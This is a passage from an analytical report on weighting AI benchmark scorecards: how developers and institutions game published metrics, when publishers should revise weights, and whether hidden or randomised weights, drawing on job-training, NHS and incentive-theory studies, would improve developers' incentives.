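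Under CRITIC, a developer could get a similar result by weakening a test's correlation with the others. Suppose three tests all correlate at 0.8 and have equal spreads, so each has a third of the weight. If some developers game the third test and its correlation with the other two drops to 0.2, its weight rises to 44 per cent. The weight would rise further if the gaming also widened the spread of that test's scores.

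Item response scaling is more resistant to this kind of gaming. If gains on a benchmark are unrelated to capability, its slope flattens and it gets less weight. But the slope can steepen, increasing the benchmark's weight, if the strongest developers also game the most. In the Benchmark Health Index, developers of capable models can raise a benchmark's impact without gaming it, just by reporting results on it.

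One developer among a hundred could have little effect on the correlations. A scorecard with nine companies is more exposed to manipulation, and so is an open leaderboard where one developer can enter dozens of variants of the same model. The publisher could compute the weights once, from results that predate the scorecard, and freeze them, but that would be a return to fixed weights.

### Agreement and value

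Correlations contain no information about how much a metric matters. In the CRITIC example, safety got 45 per cent of the weight because it was unrelated to capability and usage. If the publisher replaced the safety test with coin tosses that had the same spread, the coin tosses would also get 45 per cent, because they would be just as unrelated. A latent variable model would rightly give no weight to the coin tosses, but it would give none to the safety test either. It could also give a high weight to two tests that agree only because both reward the same answer format, even if users don't care about the format.

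The same problem would arise if Epoch AI added to its index a safety test on which more capable models did no better than weaker ones. The test's slope would be close to zero, so it would hardly affect any model's score. That is the right outcome for an index of general capability, but in a scorecard meant to reward safety, the formula would effectively remove the only metric that added new information.

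Agreement between benchmarks has limits even as a measure of capability. A forum critique, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that a tendency to score well across benchmarks gives only a distorted picture of capability. Benchmarks may agree because they all measure something useful, or because developers build and train models for similar kinds of test. To tell which, an evaluator would have to compare scores with something outside the benchmarks, such as how well models complete real work.

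Information about value has to come from people. In 2019 CMS asked the public about a tool that would let patients set the weights of the seven groups and see every hospital's rating recalculated. This is the opposite of benefit of the doubt, because the patient, not the hospital, would choose the weights. The tool would suit a patient who fears infection more than a long wait, but it would not produce a single shared ranking.

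In the original star ratings, people decided how much safety should count relative to mortality, and a formula combined the measures within each group. This division was sensible in principle, and it worked for mortality, where the measures reflected a common quality and the loadings stayed steady. The publisher of an AI scorecard could use a formula in the same way to combine several tests of one skill, after checking that a single factor dominates them. For a group as varied as safety, where one test may cover weapons and another privacy, the publisher would have to choose the weights and defend them.

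## Revising weights after gaming is found

A publisher who chooses weights by judgement can change them when developers learn to game a metric. American officials spent about twenty years revising how they scored job training centres in response to gaming. They replaced several measures that the centres had learned to exploit, but the corrections took years and the centres adapted to the new rules.

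### How job training centres timed their results

The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 funded training for poor Americans at more than 620 local centres. The programme had a budget of nearly $4 billion and served almost a million people a year, according to Martínez-Moyano and Marschke in *Exploring Change in Organizational Rule Systems*. It aimed to raise participants' long-term earnings, but its effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe what they would have earned without training. One experiment that tried to measure the effect covered only 16 centres, took seven years and cost more than $21 million, according to Courty and Marschke (2003) in *Making Government Accountable*.

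The Department of Labor therefore judged centres on quick results. The most important measure was the employment rate at termination, the share of participants who had a job on the day the centre officially closed their case. Centres that beat their targets received extra money. Courty and Marschke (2011) report in *The JTPA Incentive System* that in 1987 the awards averaged 7 per cent of a centre's budget, and the largest exceeded half of the budget.

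Centres had some choice over when to close a case. Under the previous programme, some had kept cases open for two or three years after last contact, because an open case did not count as a failure. The department responded by requiring centres to close the case of anyone who had received no services for 90 days. Many states asked it to withdraw the rule. The states supervised the centres but also answered to the department for the results, so Martínez-Moyano and Marschke argue that the states too benefited from loose rules.

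The 90-day rule still let centres choose when to close a case. If a participant had a job when training ended, centres typically closed the case at once. Otherwise they waited, closed the case as soon as the participant found work, and recorded a failure only if the 90 days ran out. Courty and Marschke calculate that employment rates would have been 20 per cent lower on average if centres had reported results on the last day of training. A reported rate of 65 per cent would then have been about 52 per cent.

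Centres also timed their failures around the end of the financial year. Suppose a centre with a target of 64 per cent has closed 100 cases, 66 of them successes, and has ten cases still open, all of them unemployed people. Closing those ten now would lower its rate to 60 per cent and it would miss the award, so it waits for the new year. A centre with 80 successes can close all ten and still reach 73 per cent, while a centre with 50 has no chance of an award anyway. Both are better off recording the failures now and starting the next year without them.

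The data matched this pattern, which is hard to explain as good training practice. When centres were doing very well or very badly against the target, they closed unemployed people's cases sooner. The centres that did this most also produced the smallest gains in participants' earnings. Courty and Marschke infer that managing the caseload took resources away from training.

### The changes of 1990 and 2000

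In 1990 the department phased out the measures taken at termination, partly because government investigators had found that these measures encouraged quick job placements with no lasting effect on skills. It relied instead on follow-up measures, some of which were already in use. These recorded whether people had a job three months after termination, how many weeks they had worked by then and how much they had earned. Results over three months depend less on the day a case closes, so there was less to gain from choosing when to close it.

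Many centres responded by supporting people for three months longer. In an early 1994 survey, nine of the eleven managers who answered the question said caseworkers had begun to monitor participants until the follow-up date. One centre called them in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13. Others offered childcare, transport or clothing allowances, or pressed employers to keep people until the third month, after which all contact stopped. Some of this help may have led to lasting jobs, but a centre could also use it to keep someone employed just long enough to count as a success at 13 weeks.

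The department also dropped a cost measure, which divided a centre's spending by the number of participants employed at termination. Officials had wanted it to reward efficiency, but budgets were fixed, so a centre could improve its result only by placing more people in jobs. The measure therefore largely duplicated the employment rate, and it discouraged longer training. Courty and Marschke date its removal to 1990, while Martínez-Moyano and Marschke give 1992, eight years after its introduction.

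The measures then changed little until 2000, although critics had warned from the start that centres would select applicants who were likely to find work anyway, and researchers had published evidence of this by 1993. The programme that took over in 2000 compared participants' earnings before and after training, extended the follow-up to six months, and surveyed participants and employers. The earnings comparison could overstate the benefit of training, because people often enrol after a drop in income and their earnings would tend to recover even if the training were worthless.

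Heckman, Heinrich and Smith found in *The Performance of Performance Standards* that selecting promising applicants had only small effects on efficiency. They also found that the short-run measures were weakly, and sometimes perversely, related to long-run results, which may have been the more serious problem. A publisher can likewise stop a visible form of gaming and be left with a metric that barely tracks the goal.

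### Testing whether a reward spoils a measure

Suppose that before any rewards exist, one centre adds $1,000 a year to its participants' earnings and places 70 per cent of them in jobs, while another adds $500 and places 60 per cent. The employment rate ranks the two correctly. Once a high employment rate earns centres money, the second centre moves staff from teaching to managing termination dates. It then reports 75 per cent employment but adds only $300 to earnings, so the employment rate ranks the worse centre first.

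*Dynamics of Performance Measurement Systems* (Marschke and Courty, 2002) turned this idea into a statistical test. Its model predicts that the correlation between a measure and the organisation's true goal changes after the organisation begins to reward the measure. Data from a government organisation provided some evidence consistent with this prediction.

A correlation can also change for unrelated reasons, such as a recession. *Testing for distortions in performance measures* applies the same test to financial measures that companies use in pay contracts. It accounts for economic circumstances with difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group under study.

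To run the test on an AI benchmark, a publisher would need an outside measure of usefulness and results from before or after the period when the benchmark counted toward the scorecard. Artificial Analysis, for example, has such results for IFBench, a test of following instructions that it removed from its main index in June 2026 but still runs on new models. If IFBench scores tracked usefulness better after the removal than before, and other tests showed no such improvement, the weight had probably encouraged gaming. The evidence would be weaker if developers had other reasons to keep training for IFBench.

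A trial period without rewards cannot show how easy a measure is to game. Courty and Marschke argue that nobody can observe this until people have a reason to game the measure, so the only way to identify a good measure is to use it. Even if a new safety test correlates strongly with real safety, it may therefore stop working once it carries half of the score.

### How sure a publisher should be before revising

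The two-metric model gives a threshold for acting on a suspicion. Safety and capability start with half of the weight each, and the publisher does not know whether developers can game the safety metric. By the welfare figures in "Minimum weights and pass/fail thresholds for safety", leaving a gameable metric's weight at a half instead of cutting it to a sixth costs 0.333 (0.583 − 0.250). If the metric is sound, the same cut is a mistake that costs 0.111 (0.750 − 0.639). With p as the chance that developers are gaming it, the cut is worthwhile when

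0.333p > 0.111(1 − p)

which means that p must exceed 25 per cent. The publisher can therefore be right to revise even when the metric is probably sound, because neglecting a gameable metric costs three times as much as wrongly cutting a sound one.

The publisher can also make a smaller cut. At p = 25 per cent, keeping the weight at 1/2 and cutting it to 1/6 both give an expected welfare of 0.625, but cutting it to 1/3 gives 0.667. In this model the best weight on safety is 1/(2 + 4p), so even a 10 per cent suspicion justifies a reduction from 0.50 to about 0.42. At p = 25 per cent, an audit that settled the question would raise expected welfare to 0.708, so it would be worth up to 0.042 a year compared with choosing the best weight without an audit.

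Changing the scorecard also makes it harder for readers to compare scores over time. Suppose this loss is 0.1. The benefit of the cut must then exceed 0.1, which raises the threshold from 25 to 47.5 per cent. If the new weights stay in force for three years, the loss is spread over that period and the threshold is only 32.5 per cent. The loss should be small when only the weights change and larger when a new test replaces an old one.

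The calculation also assumes that both kinds of mistake last equally long. If it takes three years to discover gaming but one year to discover that a cut was wrong, the loss is 1.0 from failing to act and 0.111 from acting wrongly, and the threshold falls to 10 per cent. If it takes one year to discover gaming but three to discover that a cut was wrong, both losses are 0.333 and the threshold is 50 per cent.

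In job training, problems with the measures lasted for years, which is a reason to act early. But a mistaken cut to the safety weight in an AI scorecard could last a long time, because developers with weak safety results would oppose restoring it.

### The ratchet effect

Developers also react to revisions they expect. If a good result this year leads to a tougher standard next year, people have a reason to hold back. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Courty, Heinrich and Marschke (2011), in *Setting the Standards*, discuss it in the job training programmes. The original programme started from the result of the centre at the 25th percentile nationwide and adjusted it for local conditions. One centre among 620 could hardly move that figure. The programme that replaced it in 2000 required targets to rise every year, and states negotiated them with the department, in some cases using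 their own past results. A state that did unusually well therefore risked a higher target.

In the two-metric model, suppose each extra point on safety raises the developer's own standard by 0.4 points the following year, and the developer cares equally about both years. A point that earns 0.5 now reduces next year's reward by 0.2, so the developer does 0.3 units of real safety work instead of 0.5. If the metric is sound, welfare falls from 0.75 to 0.63. This loss of 0.12 is slightly larger than the loss from wrongly cutting the metric's weight, and the publisher incurs it even without a mistaken cut. If developers expect a tougher standard whenever they do well, the publisher should want stronger evidence of gaming before revising.

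The effect is probably weaker for AI developers than for job training centres, because a developer who holds back a better model immediately loses sales and publicity. Many revisions also apply to all developers. For example, Artificial Analysis runs AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, and reserves the right to change the scale on which it converts the test's ratings as models improve. A developer who does well hastens that change, but rivals face the new scale too.

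Courty and colleagues suggest that an organisation can avoid the ratchet effect by promising never to change a standard or, more realistically, by committing to strict rules for changing it. A scorecard's publisher could commit to revising weights only when there is evidence of gaming, such as worse results on new questions, and not because of high scores alone. A developer whose safety results improved honestly would then have less reason to fear a revision. This rule would not cover saturation, where the publisher has to act because the scores are high.

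### Influence over revisions

Every revision also gives developers an opportunity to lobby for weights that suit them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* models this with a simple equation:

ωj = ωj⁰ + λ·ℓ·aj

Here ωj⁰ is the weight that test item j would have without lobbying, ℓ is the effort a developer puts into influence, aj indicates whether the item favours that developer, and λ measures how open the publisher is to influence. The developer compares the reward for a higher score with the costs of improving its system, optimising for the benchmark and lobbying. Lobbying becomes more attractive as the reward or λ increases. This result concerns incentives and does not establish how often lobbying succeeds.

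Stopping one kind of gaming can increase the lobbying pressure on the next revision. On the invented scorecard, with weights of 0.3 on capability and 0.5 on safety, moving a tenth of the total weight from safety to capability adds 0.25 to System A's score. At the costs assumed in "Fixed, published weights", its developer could gain the same amount by spending $4 million on real safety work or $200,000 on rehearsing the safety prompts. A developer willing to rehearse would lobby for the change in weights only if lobbying cost less than $200,000. If the publisher makes rehearsal useless by replacing the prompts, lobbying is worth up to $4 million.

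*The Benchmark Ceiling* suggests that capture may happen less often through the stated weights than through decisions about which abilities to test, which failures to leave out and when to retire a test.

Lobbying does not prove a revision wrong, however. According to Courty and Marschke, companies that sold classroom courses to the job training centres lobbied to have the cost measure removed. These companies stood to gain from longer and more expensive training, but the department also cited research and experience showing that the measure discouraged such training.

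Supporters of revision reply that developers can also influence a fixed formula when the publisher first writes it. A favourable weight in a five-year formula then benefits them for five years. But developers may not know at the start which metrics will favour them later. Suppose a developer thinks a metric has a 60 per cent chance of helping it each year and a 40 per cent chance of hurting it equally. The expected yearly benefit of a higher weight is then a fifth of what it would be if the developer were certain the metric would help. Over five years this adds up to one year's certain benefit. A developer who already knows the results could gain that much from a single annual revision, and there would be five such revisions in the same period.

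The fixed formula is therefore safer if developers cannot predict their strengths. But a developer who is sure of a lasting advantage, such as a large lead in coding, gains as much by influencing the original formula as by winning all five revisions, and has to lobby only once.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* recommends keeping live test items secret but publishing the procedures for choosing and replacing them. Outsiders could then see who made a decision, how they tested for contamination and how close the test was to saturation. The paper's model assumes, but does not demonstrate, that this openness improves later versions of a benchmark by making its publisher more accountable. Publishing the reasons for a revision does at least let critics check them.

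### How Artificial Analysis revises its index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index relies mainly on revision by judgement. Its published version history lists nine versions between January and November 2026, four of them beginning in September. The table shows the five that changed the set of tests most.

| Version (2026) | Added | Removed or replaced | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (January) | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | Four categories at 25% each |
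| 4.1 (June) | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom, IFBench | Agents 34%, coding 24%, scientific reasoning 24%, general 18% |
| 4.2 (September) | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | GPQA Diamond | AA-Briefcase 15%, GDP.pdf 10% |
| 4.3 (September) | AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | τ³-Banking, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | New tests take over the old tests' weights |
| 5.0 (October) | HLE-Diamond, Terminal-Bench-Science, FrontierCode 2.0, CritPt v2 | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt | Four categories at 25% each |

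The categories returned to equal weights in October, but by then they contained very different tests. Some of the January tests had been replaced by newer or harder successors. Of the rest, only AA-Omniscience, which tests knowledge and the tendency to make up answers, remained, in an updated version. Someone comparing only the category weights from January and October would think almost nothing had changed.

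Developers got little precise notice of the changes. Artificial Analysis (2026) explained on 4 September that it had held back updates to keep the index stable during recent model launches. It then decided the field was moving too fast to wait for version 5 and released version 4.2 as an interim update. It removed GPQA Diamond, a science test, because models had saturated it, and doubled the weight on private tests to 40 per cent to limit gaming. It also promised more incremental releases and a higher private share in version 5, so developers knew the general direction but not the new weights.

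GDP.pdf, which asks questions about long professional documents, entered the index in September with a weight of 10 per cent, but this fell to 5 per cent in October. A developer who had started a long project to improve at such work would have seen the reward halve within weeks. The quick change also limited the reward for rehearsing that test.

New versions make scores hard to compare over time. According to VentureBeat, top models scored 73 on the version before 4.0 and 50 or less on version 4.0. Artificial Analysis reported that in August the leading model, Claude Opus 5, scored 63 on version 4.1.1. Because the tests had become harder, a reader who compared 73 with 63 would wrongly think that the best models had become worse.

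Artificial Analysis has rescored models after correcting how a test was graded. For version 4.2, it regraded results on SciCode, a scientific programming test, after raising the time limit for running code from 60 to 300 seconds, because slow but correct programs had counted as failures. For version 5.0.1, it regraded all models on CritPt v2, a physics test. Such corrections can reuse stored answers, whereas adding a test requires new runs. During version 4.0, the firm also updated the GDPval-AA ratings after a technical fix, making an exception to its freeze on Elo ratings.

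Anthropic's models led the index both in August and after the change to version 4.2, so the top places show no obvious sign that the revision favoured a new developer. This is only a rough check, because new models had come out in between and a revision can also help a developer lower in the table. A better check would score the same models under the old and new versions and list which developers gained. If Artificial Analysis published that list with each release, readers could judge whether the changes repeatedly helped the same companies.

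### Calendar, trigger or discretion

With a fixed calendar, the publisher revises the scorecard on dates announced in advance. Developers can plan around these dates and cannot bring a revision forward by complaining or by doing well. The disadvantage is that gaming can continue until the next review. If it begins at a random time between annual reviews, it continues for six months on average, which causes a loss of 0.167 in the two-metric model. With ten years between reviews, the average loss would be 1.67. Developers can also exploit fixed dates through timing, as the training centres did at the end of the financial year. A developer could hurry out a model that does well on a gameable test just before the test loses its weight.

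An announced trigger can work faster. A publisher might write 400 new safety questions every quarter and promise to cut the test's weight if systems score at least 5 percentage points lower on them than on the old ones. The new questions would have to be equally hard, and chance could still produce a gap that large. If the old set also has 400 questions, an honest system that answers 80 per cent of both sets correctly in the long run has about a 4 per cent chance of showing such a gap. If any one of 20 such systems could set off the trigger, and their chance variations were independent, a false alarm would occur more than half the time. A trigger based on the average gap across systems, with more questions, would be more reliable.

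Developers can also adapt to a trigger. They could inflate their results by 4 points and stay below the limit, much as the training centres used all of their 90 days. A trigger also detects only the kind of gaming its designers expected. The 90-day rule stopped centres from leaving cases open for years, but a rule about closing dates could not have detected a centre that supported people for exactly 13 weeks.

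Discretion lets publishers respond to problems that nobody foresaw, but how fast they respond varies. Artificial Analysis issued four versions in a month, while the Department of Labor took six to eight years to remove one bad measure. Discretion also leaves developers with the most uncertainty and the most to gain from lobbying.

A publisher could combine the three by reviewing the weights once a year, holding the review early if a trigger is met, and allowing an independent board to act in unforeseen cases. To discourage favouritism, the board could publish its reasons and show every system's total under both the old and the new weights. It could also limit emergency changes to small cuts until the next review. In the two-metric model, cutting a gameable metric's weight from a half to a third avoids three quarters of the loss from leaving the weight unchanged, and causes a loss of only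 0.028 if the metric turns out to be sound.

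## Hidden and randomised weights

Developers can plan around any announced rule for revising a scorecard, whether the rule sets a date or a trigger. Hidden or randomised weights make planning harder, as an unseen examination does for students. The students know the syllabus but not the questions, so their safest course is to study all of it. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham recommended such examinations for the civil service in 1830. Ederer and colleagues quote his argument that hiding which part of the field the test will cover makes "aptitude of equal necessity in relation to every part".

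### Star ratings for English hospitals

In 2001 the English National Health Service began rating hospitals and other organisations from zero to three stars, using about 50 kinds of target. For the first two years, managers knew the government's priorities but learned how it would assess their organisations only about a week before the ratings came out. A new regulator took over the third round and published its list of targets before the year ended. Some people wanted the full formula before the year began.

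Bevan and Hood (2004), in *Targets, inspections, and transparency*, argued for less openness and proposed making the relative weights of hospital targets unpredictable. They cited the (probably apocryphal) Soviet nail factory that made only enormous nails because its target was in tonnes. If the planners might equally have counted the nails, the manager could not have relied on making heavy ones. But Bevan and Hood warned that too much chance would lead hospital managers to treat the assessment as a lottery and stop planning.

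*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes several ways in which hospitals and ambulance services gamed published targets. Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period when officials measured waiting times in emergency departments. Measuring in randomly chosen weeks would defeat this tactic. In a third of ambulance trusts, investigators found evidence that staff had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. Secret weights would not stop staff from falsifying the data in this way. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) therefore recommends both more uncertainty about the assessment and an independent body to audit the data.

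The hospital evidence does not show that secrecy reduced gaming, because Bevan and Hood do not compare the years of secrecy with the later ones. Published targets also coincided with large reported improvements. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in spring 2004.

### A coin toss between two weightings

In Ederer and colleagues' model, the employer announces two pay formulas and tosses a coin to choose between them after the work is done. On a scorecard, the publisher would toss the coin, and only the developer would know whether capability or safety is easier for it to improve.

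If e is the developer's effort on the cheaper task and h its effort on the dearer one, the cost of effort is

½·(e + λ·h)²

where λ, which is at least 1, measures how much dearer the second task is. Under one formula, the developer earns β per point on capability and k·β per point on safety, with k below 1. The other formula swaps the two rates. If the developer does some of both tasks, its best choice satisfies

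e + λ·h = β·(1 + k) / (λ + 1)

e − h = ln[(λ − k) / (1 − k·λ)] / [r·β·(1 − k)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm and r measures how much the developer dislikes risk. The first equation gives the total effort and the second gives the imbalance between the tasks.

Suppose each unit of safety work takes this developer 20 per cent more effort than a unit of capability work (λ = 1.2), and r is 1. The coin decides which metric earns 2.2 per point, and the other earns nothing, so k is 0. The developer then does 0.50 units of capability work and 0.42 of safety work. If the publisher instead announced a reward of 1 per point on each metric, the developer would put in just as much effort, all of it on capability.

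Risk aversion explains the difference. If the developer works only on capability, it earns either 2.2 or nothing, an average of 1.1. If it splits its effort, it earns 1.10 or 0.92, an average of 1.01. Splitting lowers its average by 0.09 but removes the risk of earning nothing. With r at 1, the developer values an even chance of 2.2 or nothing the same as a certain 0.59, so it prefers to split its effort and earn at least 0.92.

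| Reward per point (capability / safety) | Risk aversion r | Capability work | Safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1, announced | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2.2 / 0 or 0 / 2.2, by coin toss | 1 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 2.2 / 0 or 0 / 2.2, by coin toss | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 2.2 / 0 or 0 / 2.2, by coin toss | 0 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 1.47 / 0.73 or 0.73 / 1.47, by coin toss | 1 | 0.87 | 0.11 |

The last row shows that the two formulas have to differ sharply. If the coin chose between a 55/45 split and a 45/55 split with about the same total reward, the developer would do no safety work.

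A publisher could get the same balance without a coin toss by announcing that only the weaker of the two results counts, at 2.2 per point. Ignoring measurement noise, this developer would then do 0.45 units of each kind of work. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that an employer free to use any formula, however complicated, could match the incentives of the coin toss at lower cost with a transparent one. They defend the toss as easier to describe and understand, but a rule that counts the weaker result is easy to understand too.

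The case for randomising is stronger when there are too many tasks to measure. Ederer and colleagues show that rewarding a random subset of many tasks has much the same effect on effort as lowering k, and it saves the employer the cost of measuring the rest.

### When the coin toss beats announced weights

Ederer and colleagues prove that a transparent formula does better than the coin toss under any one of three conditions:

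- The employer knows which task the worker finds cheaper, so it can simply pay more for the other one.
- The worker does not dislike risk enough for the toss to produce effort on both tasks.
- Balance is not valuable enough. If the employer counts the neglected task δ times as heavily as the favoured one, the toss loses whenever δ is no greater than λ.

They also identify three settings in which the toss beats every transparent linear formula, provided that balance is valuable enough:

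- The cost difference between the tasks is very small. Under equal announced weights, even a 1 per cent difference sends all the effort to the cheaper task, whereas the toss produces nearly equal effort.
- The worker is extremely averse to risk and the measurements contain very little noise.
- The noise is very small, or it affects both measurements almost identically.

In each of these settings, the employer does almost as well as if it knew the worker's costs. The proofs cover only the extreme cases, but numerical examples for the cases in between support the same conclusion. In these examples, the toss is the better option more often when workers are more risk-averse and balance matters more.

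The third setting is hard to transfer to a scorecard because the best k there approaches −1, which means the employer would have to deduct pay for good results on the task the coin toss did not select. A publisher could hardly subtract points from a system for being safe, so it would have to use a k of 0 and accept less balanced effort.

### Tasks missing from the publisher's list

In the coin-toss model, everyone knows both tasks. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues study an evaluator who knows only some of the tasks that matter. A task here is an ability, such as answering legal questions in Swahili, not a single test question. The developer knows a different set of tasks, which may be larger because AI companies build private tests. Some important tasks may be unknown to both.

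Truong and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's knowledge has gaps, no published, fixed set of tests can guarantee the best outcome for society. The developer gains nothing from work on tasks outside the set. This is a worst-case result, and a published set might still do well if untested abilities improve when the tested ones do.

The evaluator can do better by keeping its task list secret and scoring each model on one task drawn from it at random. The developer then weights every task by the probability that the evaluator will test it. Suppose society cares equally about four skills, and a developer's fixed budget limits the sum of the squares of its four skill levels to 1. If the developer knows which two skills the evaluator can test, it reaches 0.71 on each of those and 0 on the others, an average of 0.35. If it thinks all four are equally likely to be tested, it works on all of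 them and reaches 0.50 on each, even though the evaluator can test only two.

This method works only if the developer overestimates what the evaluator can test, so an evaluator who admitted that its list covered only two skills would lose the benefit. The developer does not have to be risk-averse, since Truong and colleagues assume one who cares only about the expected score.

The researchers also limit how much society can lose if the developer's beliefs are wrong:

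loss ≤ 4·B·TV

B is the largest gap between any two models on any one task. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between each task's importance to society and the probability the developer gives it. Suppose four tasks have importance weights of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, and the developer gives them probabilities of 45, 30, 20 and 5 per cent. TV is then 0.05, and if B is 100 points, the loss is at most 20 points.

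### How secrecy wears out

A score based on one task is very noisy, so an evaluator will usually draw several per round. Developers see which tasks come up and gradually learn what the evaluator tends to test. Truong and colleagues show that after m tasks have come to light, the loss is at most

4·B·m / (m + N)

where N is the number of tasks in the pool. For a pool of 200 tasks, with 10 revealed per round, the limit grows as follows.

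| Round | Tasks revealed | Limit on the loss, as a share of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 19% |
| 3 | 30 | 52% |
| 6 | 60 | 92% |
| 7 | 70 | 104% |
| 20 | 200 | 200% |

No loss can exceed B, so the formula provides no information from round 7 onwards. Secrecy may still work then, because the actual loss may be far below the limit. A sharper inequality in the proof would halve every figure in the last column, keeping the limit below B until round 20. If the evaluator revealed only one task per round, the original limit would take 67 rounds to reach B.

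The formula assumes that the developer starts with accurate beliefs about what society needs, so studying the evaluator's habits can only mislead it. But a developer with inaccurate initial beliefs might learn something useful from the revealed tasks.

If a benchmark replaces its questions every month but keeps testing the same abilities, developers still learn which abilities count, so the evaluator has to add new kinds of task. In Truong and colleagues' model, the evaluator finds a gap in its coverage each round and moves a share ρ of its testing towards that gap. It finds large gaps more often than small ones, as it would if users complained most about the worst failures.

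With ρ at 0.1, the evaluator's initial bias halves in about seven rounds. Developers' earlier observations also go out of date, so at 10 tasks per round they never have more than the equivalent of 100 current ones. Some bias remains in the long run unless each correction covers a wide range of tasks.

Truong and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro. They took the answers of 48 AI systems to 13,542 questions and used a statistical model to reduce them to eight underlying skills. From these they built a pool of 400 tasks. The simulated evaluator knew only four of the skills and 90 of the tasks, and the simulated developer divided a fixed budget among the skills.

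When the evaluator published its tasks, the developer worked on the evaluator's four skills, no matter how many tasks there were. Under the random draw, the developer came close to the best possible result for society if it knew about all eight skills and could sample enough tasks, and did worse if it lacked either.

The researchers then ran 200 rounds, revealing between 1 and 64 tasks per round, with values of ρ from 0 to 0.2. The total loss ranged from less than 0.09 to more than 7.8, or from under 0.0005 to about 0.04 per round. For comparison, a model's value to society in the one-round version was mostly between 0.3 and 0.5. The largest losses came from revealing many tasks and correcting slowly, which Truong and colleagues consider normal practice for many benchmarks.

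The formula for the best number of tasks to reveal is only a rough guide. With ρ at 0.01, it gave about 10, while 3 worked best in the simulation. With ρ at 0.1, it gave about 12, while 34 worked best, although a wide range of numbers did nearly as well. The experiment shows that the theory is coherent when applied to realistic data about skills, but it provides no evidence about how companies behave, since nobody trained a model or tried to game a real test.

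### Hiding weights, questions or kinds of test

Secret weights stop a developer from concentrating on the metric with the best return, but rehearsal remains profitable. Suppose the publisher of the invented scorecard tosses a coin to choose between its two sets of weights, 0.6/0.2/0.2 and 0.3/0.5/0.2. On average, capability then has a weight of 0.45 and safety 0.35. At the costs assumed in "Fixed, published weights", raising the expected total by 0.1 costs about $2.2 million through capability and $2.3 million through real safety work, so the developer now has little reason to favour one over the other. Rehearsing the safety prompts achieves the same increase for $114,000.

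Fixed weights may stay secret for only one release. If the publisher reveals each system's three results and its total, a developer can work out the weights from just two systems. Only the weights 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 add up to 1 and produce both System A's total of 0.15 and System B's total of 0.80. A publisher can prevent this by drawing new weights each time or by using a more complicated rule. England's hospital regulator, for example, used unpublished rules to combine its ratings of individual services into hospital ratings, according to *Wisdom of patients*.

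Keeping questions secret stops developers from training a model on the exact prompts, but not on similar ones. Questions are also hard to keep secret, because an evaluator who tests a model on the developer's servers has to send the questions there.

Hiding the kinds of test gives the broadest protection, since developers cannot tell which abilities they can safely neglect. Truong and colleagues recommend it especially for AI safety, where the most serious failures may be ones that nobody has listed. It is also the hardest kind of secrecy to justify, because a developer who loses points on a test it could not have expected will call the result unfair, and a small developer may have no private tests from which to learn what else might matter.

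### Noisy rankings

If the publisher of the invented scorecard tossed a coin every quarter to choose between its two sets of weights, first place could switch between Systems A and B even though neither had changed. Averaging over many tosses would steady the ranking, but it would also remove the risk that makes developers balance their work.

An employee has to accept the pay set by the coin toss, but anyone who can see a system's individual results can compute its total under both sets of weights and average the two. If buyers look at that average, developers again face something like announced equal weights. The toss therefore influences developers only to the extent that buyers and journalists act on the official total.

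Random tests misrank systems less often if every system gets the same tasks. Suppose each system's results vary across 200 tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, but the difference between two systems varies by only 8 points, because the same tasks are hard for both. One system averages 3 points higher across all 200 tasks. If the evaluator draws ten tasks separately for each system, the worse system scores higher about 37 per cent of the time. If both get the same ten tasks, this falls to 11 per cent. But using the same tasks requires all the systems to be ready before the draw, and developers release models throughout the year.

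### Leaks, favours and outside checks

Secrecy makes inside information valuable, so a publisher's employee who knew the weights in advance could sell them. In the coin-toss example, the developer's reward is worth about 0.50 after deducting effort and an allowance for risk. If the developer learned the result of the toss before starting work, it could put all its effort into the rewarded metric, and its net reward would average 2.05.

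A publisher who can choose the weights after seeing the results can also favour a friend and claim the weights were random. Ederer and colleagues find that this kind of discretion works well for an employer, who saves money by paying the higher rate for the weaker result, which gives workers even more reason to balance their effort. A scorecard's publisher does not pay the reward, so it does not have this motive to give the weaker result more weight.

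Outsiders are also less able to find mistakes in a secret test. The software fault that gave some models zeros on GSM8K and the faulty problems in SWE-benchVerified were both found in tests whose contents people could examine. Similar faults in a secret test could distort scores for years. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private benchmarks can make evaluators less accountable to the public.

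Computer security experts have argued about secrecy for much longer. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the case against it to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They accept that hiding a well-designed system can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on secrecy as the main defence, because it creates false confidence and keeps out the people who would find the flaws. They write about openness in AI systems generally, but the point also applies to scorecards. If a safety test measures only whether a model recognises certain phrases, hiding the phrases does not make it a good test of safety.

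### Developers who prefer the gamble

The coin toss leads developers to balance their effort only if they dislike risk, and competition for first place can make them seek it. Suppose a coin toss decides between weights of 0.8/0.2 and 0.2/0.8, and the leading system scores 60 on both metrics. A challenger that scored 58 on both would lose either way. If it instead specialised and scored 75 and 35, its total would be 67 or 43, so it would take first place half the time.

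A developer who can enter two systems does better still. One specialises in the first metric and the other in the second, so whichever way the coin falls, one of them totals 67. The publisher could accept only one entry per developer. It could also publish grades instead of ranks, so that a developer gains less from coming first.

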